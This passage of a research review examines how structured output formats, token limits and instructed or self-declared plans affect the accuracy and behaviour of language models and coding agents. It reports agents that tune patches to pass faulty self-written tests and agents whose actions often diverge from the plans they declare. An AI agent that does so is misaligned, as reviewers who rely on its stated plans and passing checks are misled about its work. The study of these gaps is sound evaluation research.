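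Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. The software stopped each reply after 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, only 2% were cut off and accuracy rose to 84.0%. That is higher than the 80.7% from the detailed prose prompt in the main run, so there is little sign that JSON itself damaged Haiku's reasoning. Haiku's replies also tend to be long, with a median of 665 tokens on problems that both models solved with the short prompt, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

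By contrast, none of GPT-4o-mini's replies hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation may well hold for this older and weaker model, though the experiment can't show what happened inside it.

The two studies of Haiku differ in difficulty, schema length and token limit. Difficulty probably matters least, because Haiku solved 91.8% of Lee and colleagues' mathematics problems in prose and 88.7% of Fan's. Fan's prompt for the long JSON ran to 1,774 characters, but when Fan asked for only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%. Either a short schema or a generous token limit removes most of the accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues had both, with a two-field schema and 8,192 tokens allowed per reply from the start.

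The evidence that Sonnet tolerates the long JSON format is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-JSON runs with Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores with other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service rather than to the format. But if the change affected only the runs with the long schema, Sonnet was sensitive to that schema on the changed service. Developers who rely on a hosted model can't rule out a similar drop.

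The samples are also small. With 100 problems, a score can move six to ten points either way depending on which problems happen to be chosen. Fan's reported margins don't include this variation, because they cover only repeated runs on the same problems. Haiku's 36-point fall is far outside that six-to-ten-point range, but most differences of three or four points are within it.

The effect nearly disappears on easy problems. All four models stayed within 4 points of their prose scores when they answered 100 GSM8K problems in the long JSON format. The effect also depends on the kind of task. In single runs of 100 questions each, the long format raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that law questions benefit when the model is forced to consider every option, whereas physics questions require an unbroken chain of steps.

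Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these experiments, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 harder competition problems with a required format. The net difference of seven problems isn't statistically significant. When the model reasoned before replying, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first, so the smaller gap is the more relevant comparison for it.

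Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues' *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models through Causal Inference* (2026). By Fan's account, they found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios and suspected that other differences between the tests had produced many of the earlier results. That fits the faults in the 2024 prompts and the flat scores on easy problems. It doesn't prove that formats are harmless, because we would expect real losses in only a few scenarios if the damage is limited to hard tasks, long schemas and weaker models.

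### Reasoning before, inside or after the answer

The order of the fields explains some of the worst scores. JSON mode let the model choose that order, and in the 2024 tests every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Last Letter task gave the answer before the reason. The reason could then only justify letters already chosen. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a service that enforces a full schema. The model scored 86% on Last Letter with that service, compared with 76% in JSON mode and 83% in prose.

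A format with no reasoning field can lower accuracy even more. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON with only an answer, it solved 17% of the hard mathematics problems. Adding one reasoning field raised this to 59%, slightly above its prose score. Haiku scored about 90% with either version. Fan did not enforce the format with a mask, so Haiku may have worked through the problem outside the JSON.

Forced function calls produced the lowest score in Fan's experiments. In a function call, the model returns the name of a function and its arguments instead of an ordinary reply, which is also how many agents issue their actions. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer with a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model went straight to the arguments and used a median of 328 tokens, less than half as many as in prose. When Fan let it choose whether to call the function, it did so for only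 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. When it had one turn to reason and another to make the call, it scored 59%, which suggests that the call does little or no harm if the model can reason first.

Fan then tried a prompt in which the model solves the problem in prose and converts its solution to JSON afterward. This raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to GPT-4o-mini's prose score of 59.6%. Fan attributes the gains to delaying the JSON, but the prompt also asked for a much simpler object than the long schema did. When the models filled in a medium schema with similar fields to that object, without reasoning first, Haiku scored 86.0% and GPT-4o-mini 47.1%. The two prompts were tested in separate runs, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the shorter schema explains Haiku's recovery, and that the delay may have helped GPT-4o-mini by several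 points.

Lee and colleagues provide firmer evidence for reasoning first. They had the open models answer in prose, then reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. Letting the models reason before a single structured reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. The prompt still asked for the format while the models reasoned, but they hardly mentioned it in their reasoning and wrote more when the question was harder.

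Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside the JSON with reasoning before it, keeping the mask on in both cases. The mask also enforced simple constraints on the answer, such as requiring four letters for a Last Letter answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the open models they tested.

| Model | GSM8K, reasoning inside JSON | GSM8K, reasoning before JSON | Last Letter, inside | Last Letter, before |
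|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 75.8 | 9.8 | 65.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 88.9 | 92.8 |

Older and smaller models lost a lot of accuracy when they had to reason inside the JSON object, while newer ones lost a few points or none. LLaMA-3-8B's 2% is far below the 77% that Kurt got from the same model on the same task, also with a mask and a reasoning field. The main reason is probably that Kurt's prompt included a worked example in the required JSON and the other prompt didn't, though the setups differed in other ways too. In Lee and colleagues' tests of newer open models, however, most of the loss remained even with examples.

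When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only whether the mask was on, the mask nearly always matched or raised accuracy. The biggest gains are misleading. Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K with reasoning inside the JSON, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had parsed, and Nguyen and colleagues counted the rest as wrong. The comparison is cleaner for Qwen3-8B on Last Letter, where a mask that enforced only the format left the score at 75.6% and the four-letter rule raised it to 79.6%. For LLaMA-3-8B, with reasoning before the JSON, the same rule added 17.4 points. Part of that gain came from reformatting answers, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene", and part came from recovering letters that the model had listed correctly and then dropped.

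Nguyen and colleagues also constrained the reasoning itself by forcing each reply to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points, even though a fixed opening is about the mildest structure anyone could impose on reasoning.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model writes freely until it produces the marker that ends its reply. The software then turns on the mask and has the model add a short JSON object with its answer. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B scored 66.2% when a program looked for a set phrase in the prose and 77.9% with the added object. Since the reasoning is identical in both cases, the whole 11.7-point gain comes from better extraction of the answer.

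Accuracy can fall if the mask turns on too early. In another version, where an opening brace also turned it on, GSM8K accuracy fell by more than 30%, presumably because models write braces in the middle of their calculations. The marker at the end of a reply avoids this but adds 5 to 20 tokens.

### Valid objects with wrong content

A well-formed reply with a wrong value is harder to notice than a broken reply because it can pass every format check. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this trade-off in three models small enough to run on a phone, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered simple generated questions, either with JSON requested in the prompt or with a mask that allowed only an answer field. The mask raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but it also raised the share of replies that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

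With the mask, the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the 19.7% includes correct values in replies that a program couldn't use. Counting only usable replies, accuracy was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. The difference was clearest in arithmetic, where 32% of answers were correct without the mask but only 3% were both correct and usable. With the mask, both figures were 5%. The mask had mostly replaced unusable replies, right and wrong, with usable wrong ones. As in the two-token example, this is worse for a developer who would otherwise reject broken replies and try again.

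Ray's second experiment is closer to what an agent does. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn a meeting request into a calendar call with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt requested JSON, all 200 calls were valid and 91.5% were correct. All 200 were still valid when a mask enforced the same object, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. For example, the model wrote 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, which a calendar would have accepted.

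This result is hard to explain. If the unmasked calls were already valid, a mask that allows every valid object should not have made correct calls rarer under the same prompt. So either the prompts or settings differed, or the software blocked something that the validity check accepts, such as another order of fields, different spacing or the model's usual way of splitting text into tokens. Ray does not identify the cause, but notes that another small model's accuracy changed with the decoding software. The 43.5-point loss is better treated as a warning about one combination of model and software than as an estimate of how masking usually affects accuracy.

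A larger commercial model, GPT-5.4-nano, failed in a similar way. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it lost 59 points on mathematics when the service enforced an XML format, but less than 3 when the prompt only requested it. When XML was enforced, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt, and enforcing JSON did not hurt GPT-5.4-nano's performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had optimized the newer model's structured-output training for JSON, and that this training did not carry over to other formats.

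That phrase would look perfectly natural in a plan field, and a schema would accept it there.

### From accuracy to action

Formats reduce accuracy when they require an answer or function call before any reasoning, or a long nested schema under a tight token limit. Small and older models lose the most accuracy in both cases. In these tests, recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they wrote a short object with the reasoning field first, and open models lost much less when they could reason before starting the object. The four-step plan for repairing `mean` is a short object, so these results give little reason to expect a large loss if a current model writes it after reasoning freely. However, none of these tests measured a programming agent, whose work differs in several ways from answering a question with one correct answer.

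If an agent issues a broken command, it gets an error message and can try again, so some of the failures that lower a benchmark score would delay it by only a turn. But a valid command with a wrong value takes effect immediately, and the agent may build on it for many steps before anything looks wrong. A format that replaces broken replies with valid but wrong ones could therefore harm an agent more than the format's benchmark accuracy suggests.

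An agent also chooses among acceptable actions, and a format can influence that choice without making any answer wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave 44 models open requests such as "Name a tree", in prose and in a structured format. In prose, 94% of the tree answers were "oak". The structured format made answers even more uniform overall, and average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Taken individually, only six models changed clearly, all toward the most common answer. A required format might likewise push an agent that is repairing `mean` toward the most conventional patch. The experiments did not test this, and an accuracy score would not show it.

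Fan's long schema comes closest to a structured plan. Before calculating, the model had to describe its strategy and list the operations it would need, in order. In the main runs, this changed Sonnet's accuracy by less than a point. Fan scored only the final number, so we can't tell from the scores whether Sonnet followed its list of operations.

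## Experiments that change the plan an agent is told to follow

An agent leaves a record of every command it runs, so researchers can compare its actions with a plan step by step. They can also give it a different plan for the same task and see whether its actions change. Liu and colleagues did both in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model search, edit and test a code repository.

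The study ran SWE-agent with four models: the reasoning models GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, and Devstral-small, which specializes in code. Most runs attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Of the eight versions of the system prompt, one had no plan and seven had a plan based on the familiar sequence of navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the fix. SWE-agent did not enforce any of the plans.

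### Scoring a run against its plan

To measure plan adherence, Liu and colleagues first label each action with a phase. Work outside the plan, such as running tests that the repository already contains, gets a label of its own. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Let $\ell$ be the largest number of plan phases whose first appearances come in the planned order. The three measures are

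$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\ell}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

Coverage falls when the agent skips a phase, order falls when it does phases in the wrong sequence, and fidelity falls when it does something outside the plan. The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{adherence} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

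In one recorded run, the agent read files, edited the code and submitted its patch without writing a test. It completed two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Those two phases were in the right order, but the order score is also out of four, so it is 0.5 as well. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

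In another run, the agent wrote tests before reading the code. Reproduction first appeared at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four were in the planned order, which gives an order score of 0.75 and an overall score of about 0.91.

Skipping a phase lowers the score much more than misplacing one, because it reduces both coverage and order. The labels also record only the kind of action, so an irrelevant reproduction test still gets full credit.

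Scores from different plans are hard to compare because the score depends on the plan as well as the run. For example, a run in which the agent navigates, patches and validates scores 0.83 under the standard plan but 1 under a plan without the reproduction step.

### With the standard plan and with none

Adherence to the standard plan varied a good deal between models. The last column of the table shows what the agents tended to do when the prompt contained no plan, only an instruction to change the code to meet the issue's requirements.

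| Model | Adherence when the issue was resolved | Adherence when it was not | Issues resolved | Usual phases with no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% | all four, in the standard order |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% | navigate and patch |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% | the standard ones, often without reproduction |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% | navigate and patch |

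Devstral-small followed the plan almost perfectly and lost points mainly for running existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases.

Resolved runs had slightly higher adherence for three of the four models, though the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difficulty of an issue can affect both adherence and success, so this doesn't show that following the plan helped. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy issues but still resolved them, so its resolved runs had lower adherence overall. On hard issues alone, its adherence averaged 0.83 for resolved runs and 0.68 for unresolved runs.

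Removing the plan is a better test. All four models resolved fewer issues without it. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, larger for DeepSeek-V3 and largest for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the issues that the models resolved only with the standard plan were of medium difficulty.

The plan also did some harm. Each model failed to resolve between 11 and 34 issues with the plan that it resolved without it. Liu and colleagues read some of these runs and found a common cause. The standard plan had led the agent to write a reproduction test, the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that in some of these cases the model had already seen the solution in training.

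### Removing, adding and reordering phases

When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests anyway, but less consistently than with no plan. Their success rates also fell notably. The omission seems to have worked partly as an instruction not to reproduce the bug, which suppressed a helpful habit.

Leaving validation out of the plan hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch and correct its faulty patches. The omission hurt Devstral-small less than leaving out reproduction did, and it only slightly hurt DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan.

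Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan can be worse than no plan. The evidence is fairly good for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Removing the whole plan lowered both models' performance only a little, while removing a single phase lowered it more. A developer who isn't sure a plan is complete may do better to leave it out, at least with a model that already works well without one.

Adding sensible steps did not help much either. In one version, the agent had to run the repository's existing tests at the start and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did this in some form, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer issues, possibly because the long test output led it to repair the test environment instead of finding the bug. Another version added a summary of the changes before submission, which made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1.

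In the reordered version, the agent was told to patch before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small mostly ignored this instruction. Its order score on resolved issues fell from 0.99 to 0.75, which is exactly the score of a run that keeps the old sequence. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching and resolved 196 issues instead of 191, but that gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at issues with stable results.

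The most successful change was to repeat the standard plan every five steps. Liu and colleagues report that this raised the success rate of all four models. The result fits their suggestion that a plan loses influence as code and error messages accumulate after it. But repeating the plan also reminds the agent of the task in general, and they did not compare it with a reminder that contained no plan. A sentence such as "keep working on the reported bug" might have produced some of the same improvement.

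### The effect of a plan is a difference

High adherence may only reflect habits learned in training, so the runs without a plan serve as the baseline. Let $Y$ be whatever we want to explain, such as whether the agent writes a reproduction test or whether it resolves the issue. The average effect of the plan is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{plan in the prompt}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{no plan in the prompt}\,]$$

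with the same issues, model and software in both terms. Adherence describes only the runs behind the first term.

Devstral-small had the highest adherence of the four models, but it did much the same things without a plan and lost little by not having one. When the plan put the steps in a different order, the model mostly kept to its usual one. Anyone who saw only its runs under the standard plan would probably have overestimated how much the plan guided it.

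DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest adherence on average and lost the most when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can help an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't follow it properly. A simpler explanation may be that the plan did change what the agent did, but not enough to produce a high adherence score. With the plan, DeepSeek-R1 covered about 70% of the four phases. Without it, most runs only navigated and patched, which is 50%. Devstral-small had almost no room for a similar change. If so, the benefit of a plan depends on how much it changes what the agent usually does, and whether that change is an improvement, rather than on how closely the agent follows it.

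### Broken tool calls and run-to-run variation

DeepSeek-R1's results need particular caution because the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 500 issues when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan asked for a closing summary. In these cases, it wrote its commands as plain text instead of in the format SWE-agent expects, got repeated errors and eventually stopped.

A summary at the end has almost nothing to do with repairing a bug, so these failures are very little evidence about whether the added step was a good idea. Liu and colleagues think changing the plan destabilized the model, but something else about those runs may have differed. Either way, a run that ends early skips most of the phases, and its low adherence score can't be distinguished from that of an agent that ignored the plan. If malformed calls also ended some of the no-plan runs, they would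 explain part of the large loss there.

Liu and colleagues also ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. The outcome was the same all three times for 401 of the 500 issues with GPT-5 mini, but for only 287 with DeepSeek-R1. They did too few runs in total to have repeated every other plan three times, so a modest gap between two plans could easily be chance.

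They deal with this by re-examining only the issues whose outcome never changed under the standard plan. Adherence scores stayed nearly the same. For each model, between 4 and 16 of the issues it had resolved only without a plan remained. Some of these successes may still be luck. If an agent has a 20% chance of resolving an issue on any attempt, it will fail three times in a row about half the time, and a success on the fourth attempt, made without the plan, would then look like a benefit of removing it.

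SWE-bench Verified has been public long enough that models may have trained on its solutions, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and probably less contaminated. Adherence fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models went back and forth between navigating and patching and often never reached validation. This test used only 31 issues, chosen because at least one of the models had resolved them with the standard plan. That choice biases any comparison of success rates toward the standard plan, so the test is more informative about behaviour than about which plan works best.

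### How often an agent should plan

The standard plan in SWE-agent covers the whole job, whereas a ReAct agent may write a new thought before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should stop to plan. They used Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, and a maze-like puzzle in which the agent sees only the nearby part of a graph. Llama-3.3-70B played 100 random versions of each. They prompted the model never to plan, to plan before every action, or to plan at fixed intervals.

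| Planning in Crafter | Share of maximum reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Before every action | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning before every action used about 69 times as many tokens as never planning and barely improved results. In the graph puzzle, the agent that always planned returned to its position from two steps earlier more often than any other agent. Paglieri and colleagues think each new plan gave it another chance to change course. The agent that never planned also went back often, so planning some of the time did make movement more consistent.

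They describe an intermediate optimum as a consistent trend across models, but their further tests fit that trend less clearly. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph puzzle when it planned never or about once. It also did badly at Crafter when it had to plan at every step, partly because it confused the required plan tag with similar tags from its training. A plan format can apparently interfere with an agent just by resembling something from the model's training.

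These models did no separate reasoning before they acted, so agents that never planned wrote no reasoning at all. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of reasoning in general. Models that reason before every reply could well gain less from an extra plan every few steps.

One compromise is to tell the agent to plan only when it needs to. Llama-3.3-70B could not do this reliably and tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model planned at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

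In the imitation stage, one version of the model was trained on actions with plans and another on the same actions without them. The version with plans scored 0.343 and the other 0.286. After reinforcement learning, their scores rose to 0.387 and 0.298. The small model now scored slightly higher than the best 70-billion-parameter agent and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, learning to plan lowered performance to 0.210, compared with 0.274 for an agent that never planned.

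In another experiment, the researchers slightly penalized the agent for every token of planning. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write out much of its strategy. If so, this agent presents the same difficulty as Devstral-small, because a written plan may add little once training has instilled a good procedure.

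### Thinking tools and lists

Developers can also give an agent a tool for thinking and let it decide when to use it. In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool for Claude. As Willison (2025) pointed out in *The "think" tool*, the tool does nothing except add the model's text to a log. The logged text is much like a thought in ReAct.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer-service conversations. For a retailer, the share of tasks completed rose from 78.3% to 81.2%. For an airline with more complicated rules, it rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but only when the prompt also contained examples of how to reason about a request. Anthropic didn't report a run with those examples and no tool, so the examples may account for much of that gain. On SWE-bench, the tool raised the score by 1.6%. Anthropic has since recommended using its models' built-in reasoning instead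 in most cases.

OpenAI reports a similar gain for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it replies. A prompt that made it plan explicitly between tool calls raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%.

A tool of this kind, a thinking scratchpad, made a bigger difference on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that uses several specialized agents on each puzzle. When the researchers removed the scratchpad from one agent, the share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, and the cost fell by 32%. They couldn't tell whether the scratchpad helped because of its separate format or because the agent wrote more reasoning.

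The largest test of such tools in programming found almost no benefit. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 65 recent bug reports, with ten attempts at each report under each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. The baseline agent had only a command line. One variant added a scratchpad for free-form thoughts. Another added a list where the agent could record hypotheses about the bug, give each a confidence level and later mark it as confirmed or rejected. This is probably the closest of these experiments to a task list. A third variant added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, but nowhere to write down thoughts.

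Overall success rates were similar for all of them. The table shows a stricter measure, the chance that five attempts at the same issue would all succeed.

| Model | Command line only | With scratchpad | With hypothesis list | With search and edit tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 4.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 26.8% | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 27.9% | 31.5% | 31.3% |

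The scratchpad lowered this figure slightly for every model, and the hypothesis list had no consistent effect. Differences of one or two points on 65 issues mean little, but a large benefit would have shown up.

The records suggest why there was none. Much of the scratchpad text closely resembled the reasoning that the same model wrote without a scratchpad. The hypothesis list could hold several explanations, but the agents seldom used it to compare them. In most runs they either never opened it or recorded a single hypothesis, often near the beginning, and updated it near the end.

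By contrast, the search and edit tools more than doubled the weakest model's figure by preventing malformed commands and broken edits. This model benefited more from structured actions than from a structured place to write about them.

Xu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to lightweight tools that the agent may ignore. A required field might have a larger effect, though the agent could equally fill it with the same reasoning under a new label. *Lita (2025)* adds some evidence that the model's strength matters. Its tests on a set of programming exercises included an agent with only a command line and another that also had tools for thinking and planning. Strong models did as well or better with only a command line, while weaker ones still needed explicit tools for editing and reasoning.

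Thinking before acting may matter more during training. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of tool use that each took four or more tool calls. When they kept only the examples with the most reasoning before each call, while keeping the total amount of training text roughly the same, the model scored higher on all five tests after reinforcement learning. It did not consistently use tools more often. The result concerns what a model learns from worked examples, so asking a finished model for more reasoning may not have the same effect.

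### Plans that contain something new

Unlike a scratchpad, which contains only what the agent can already work out, an instructed plan can bring in outside knowledge, and this may be where it helps most. Paglieri and colleagues had a person write plans for their trained Crafter agent, such as where to place a crafting table before making an iron pickaxe. With these plans, the agent collected a diamond and finished the game, which it had never done alone. This took about 20 attempts, so the result shows that a person's plans can extend what the agent achieves, but not how reliably they do so. The agent followed such plans well only after reinforcement learning.

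Salesforce's SAGE system gets the new information from the agent's own first attempt at a programming task. The system condenses that attempt into a plan, and the agent starts again with the plan in its context. Liu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such plans can improve performance. Unlike the four generic phases, the plan can name the file where the bug turned out to be. Separating the effect of the plan from the effect of a second try would require a comparison with an agent that also gets two attempts but starts the second without a plan.

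## Comparisons of the plan an agent declares with what it does

An agent that declares its own plan has already read the task, unlike the developers who supply an instructed plan, so a reviewer may well treat the declared plan as a forecast of the agent's commands. Oota and colleagues tested how good that forecast is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were 134 household jobs in the text game ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web and 204 in WebArena, and the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

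Each model worked under three conditions: an ordinary ReAct loop with no plan, the same loop with the model's own plan as context, and an enforced plan, where the program for the model's declared mode (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search) supplied the steps. Only the plan-as-context runs show whether an agent follows a plan it is free to ignore.

### Matching steps to actions

A rule-based checker compares each plan with the actions that followed. It first discards any text that doesn't describe an action. Then, using rules written for each benchmark, it looks for an action with the same intent and target as each remaining step. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the declared order, though other actions may come between them. The checker considers all possible pairings rather than taking the first match it finds, so an early coincidental match can't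 distort the result.

In one recorded run, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean it, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in the machine. It found the mug on the second countertop it visited, then did the rest as planned. Under the checker's rule, this run counts as following the plan despite the extra visit.

A run fails if the agent skips even one planned step. If the agent repairing `mean` opened the file, patched it and validated the patch but skipped the reproduction test, it would score the same as an agent that ignored its entire plan. The checker also records only whether the agent attempted an action, not whether the action worked.

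The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the plan, with the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

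Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which omits the lowest result, 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. The higher figures on WebArena probably come from differences in the tasks or the matching rules. The paper attributes them to shorter plans, but in its table the average WebArena plan has 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as many as on the other benchmarks, and agents on WebArena also kept more of the plans of any given length.

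Longer plans fared much worse, but this is partly a result of the scoring. Suppose an agent carries out each step in its place with probability $r$, regardless of how long the plan is. It then keeps a plan of $m$ steps with probability

$$\Pr(\text{plan kept}) = r^{m}$$

With $r = 0.85$, the chance that an agent carries out every step is 44% for a five-step plan and 20% for a ten-step plan. We can estimate $r$ from each model's plans of four or five steps and use it to predict the result for six or seven. Taking 4.5 and 6.5 as the typical lengths, the prediction is within about seven percentage points of the observed figure in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions are both on ALFWorld, where the formula predicts 23% for Qwen and 36% for Gemma, but the checker found 10% and 5%. So for plans of this length, agents mostly seem to miss steps at a steady rate, and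 longer plans are less likely to be carried out in full because they have more steps to miss.

Oota and colleagues also report that agents rarely follow hierarchical plans, which split a task into subgoals. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49% of its sequential plans and less than 1% of its hierarchical ones. But the hierarchical plans were also longer, averaging 10.0 steps compared with 4.3 for the sequential ones, so length alone could explain much of the gap.

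### How much the checker's verdict means

To test the checker, two people independently judged whether the agent had kept its plan in 100 of the ALFWorld runs. Oota and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people agreed on 71% of the runs, but they would have agreed on about 55% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.35. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other.

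Oota and colleagues conclude that the checker is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. That's true, but it is weak support for the checker because people agree so little. If two careful readers can't settle whether an agent kept its plan, the concept is vague, and a figure such as 27% depends heavily on how the rules resolve doubtful cases. The test also covered only ALFWorld, and the matching rules differ for each benchmark.

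Some departures from the plan are probably good decisions. The study's definitions allow an agent that declares a sequential plan to revise the remaining steps after each observation. DeepSeek declared this mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in every round, yet the checker compared its actions with the original list. If an agent expected a mug on the countertop, found it in the sink and skipped a step, the checker would have recorded a failure even though the agent had acted as it said it would. Search plans raise a similar problem because they list competing alternatives. One gave two routes for heating a tomato, depending on whether it was in the fridge or on the countertop, so a sensible agent would follow only one.

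Other features of the test raise the score. An agent has to pick up a mug before cleaning it, so many ALFWorld plans list steps in the only order the game allows. An agent that had never seen the plan might match it just as well. Scoring the no-plan runs against plans for the same tasks would have shown how much of the match comes from the task itself, but Oota and colleagues did not do this.

These percentages also can't be compared with the adherence scores of 0.72 to 0.92 that Liu and colleagues found for instructed plans, because those scores give partial credit and cover only four broad phases. The problems on both sides make the table an imprecise measure of how often agents fail to carry out the steps they declare. It still suggests that, with these models, a reviewer should not assume every step of a declared plan will happen, especially when the plan has more than about five steps.

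### Plans that look good

The judge model's grades correlated only weakly with success on ALFWorld, so they give a reviewer little help in predicting whether the agent will succeed. Of the 20 correlations that Oota and colleagues calculated, 11 were negative and none exceeded 0.181 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in success.

Higher average plan grades did not go with higher task success either. The plans DeepSeek wrote for its own ReAct loop averaged 2.84 out of 3, and the agent completed 48% of the tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53, and 91% of the tasks succeeded. Success evidently depended far more on what happened after planning than on how the plan read.

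### What enforced plans add

Simply having the plan in context made little difference to success. The success rate rose in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other six, always by less than five percentage points. Enforcing the plan often made more difference. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek completed.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as context | Model's chosen mode, enforced | Best mode, enforced |
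|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |
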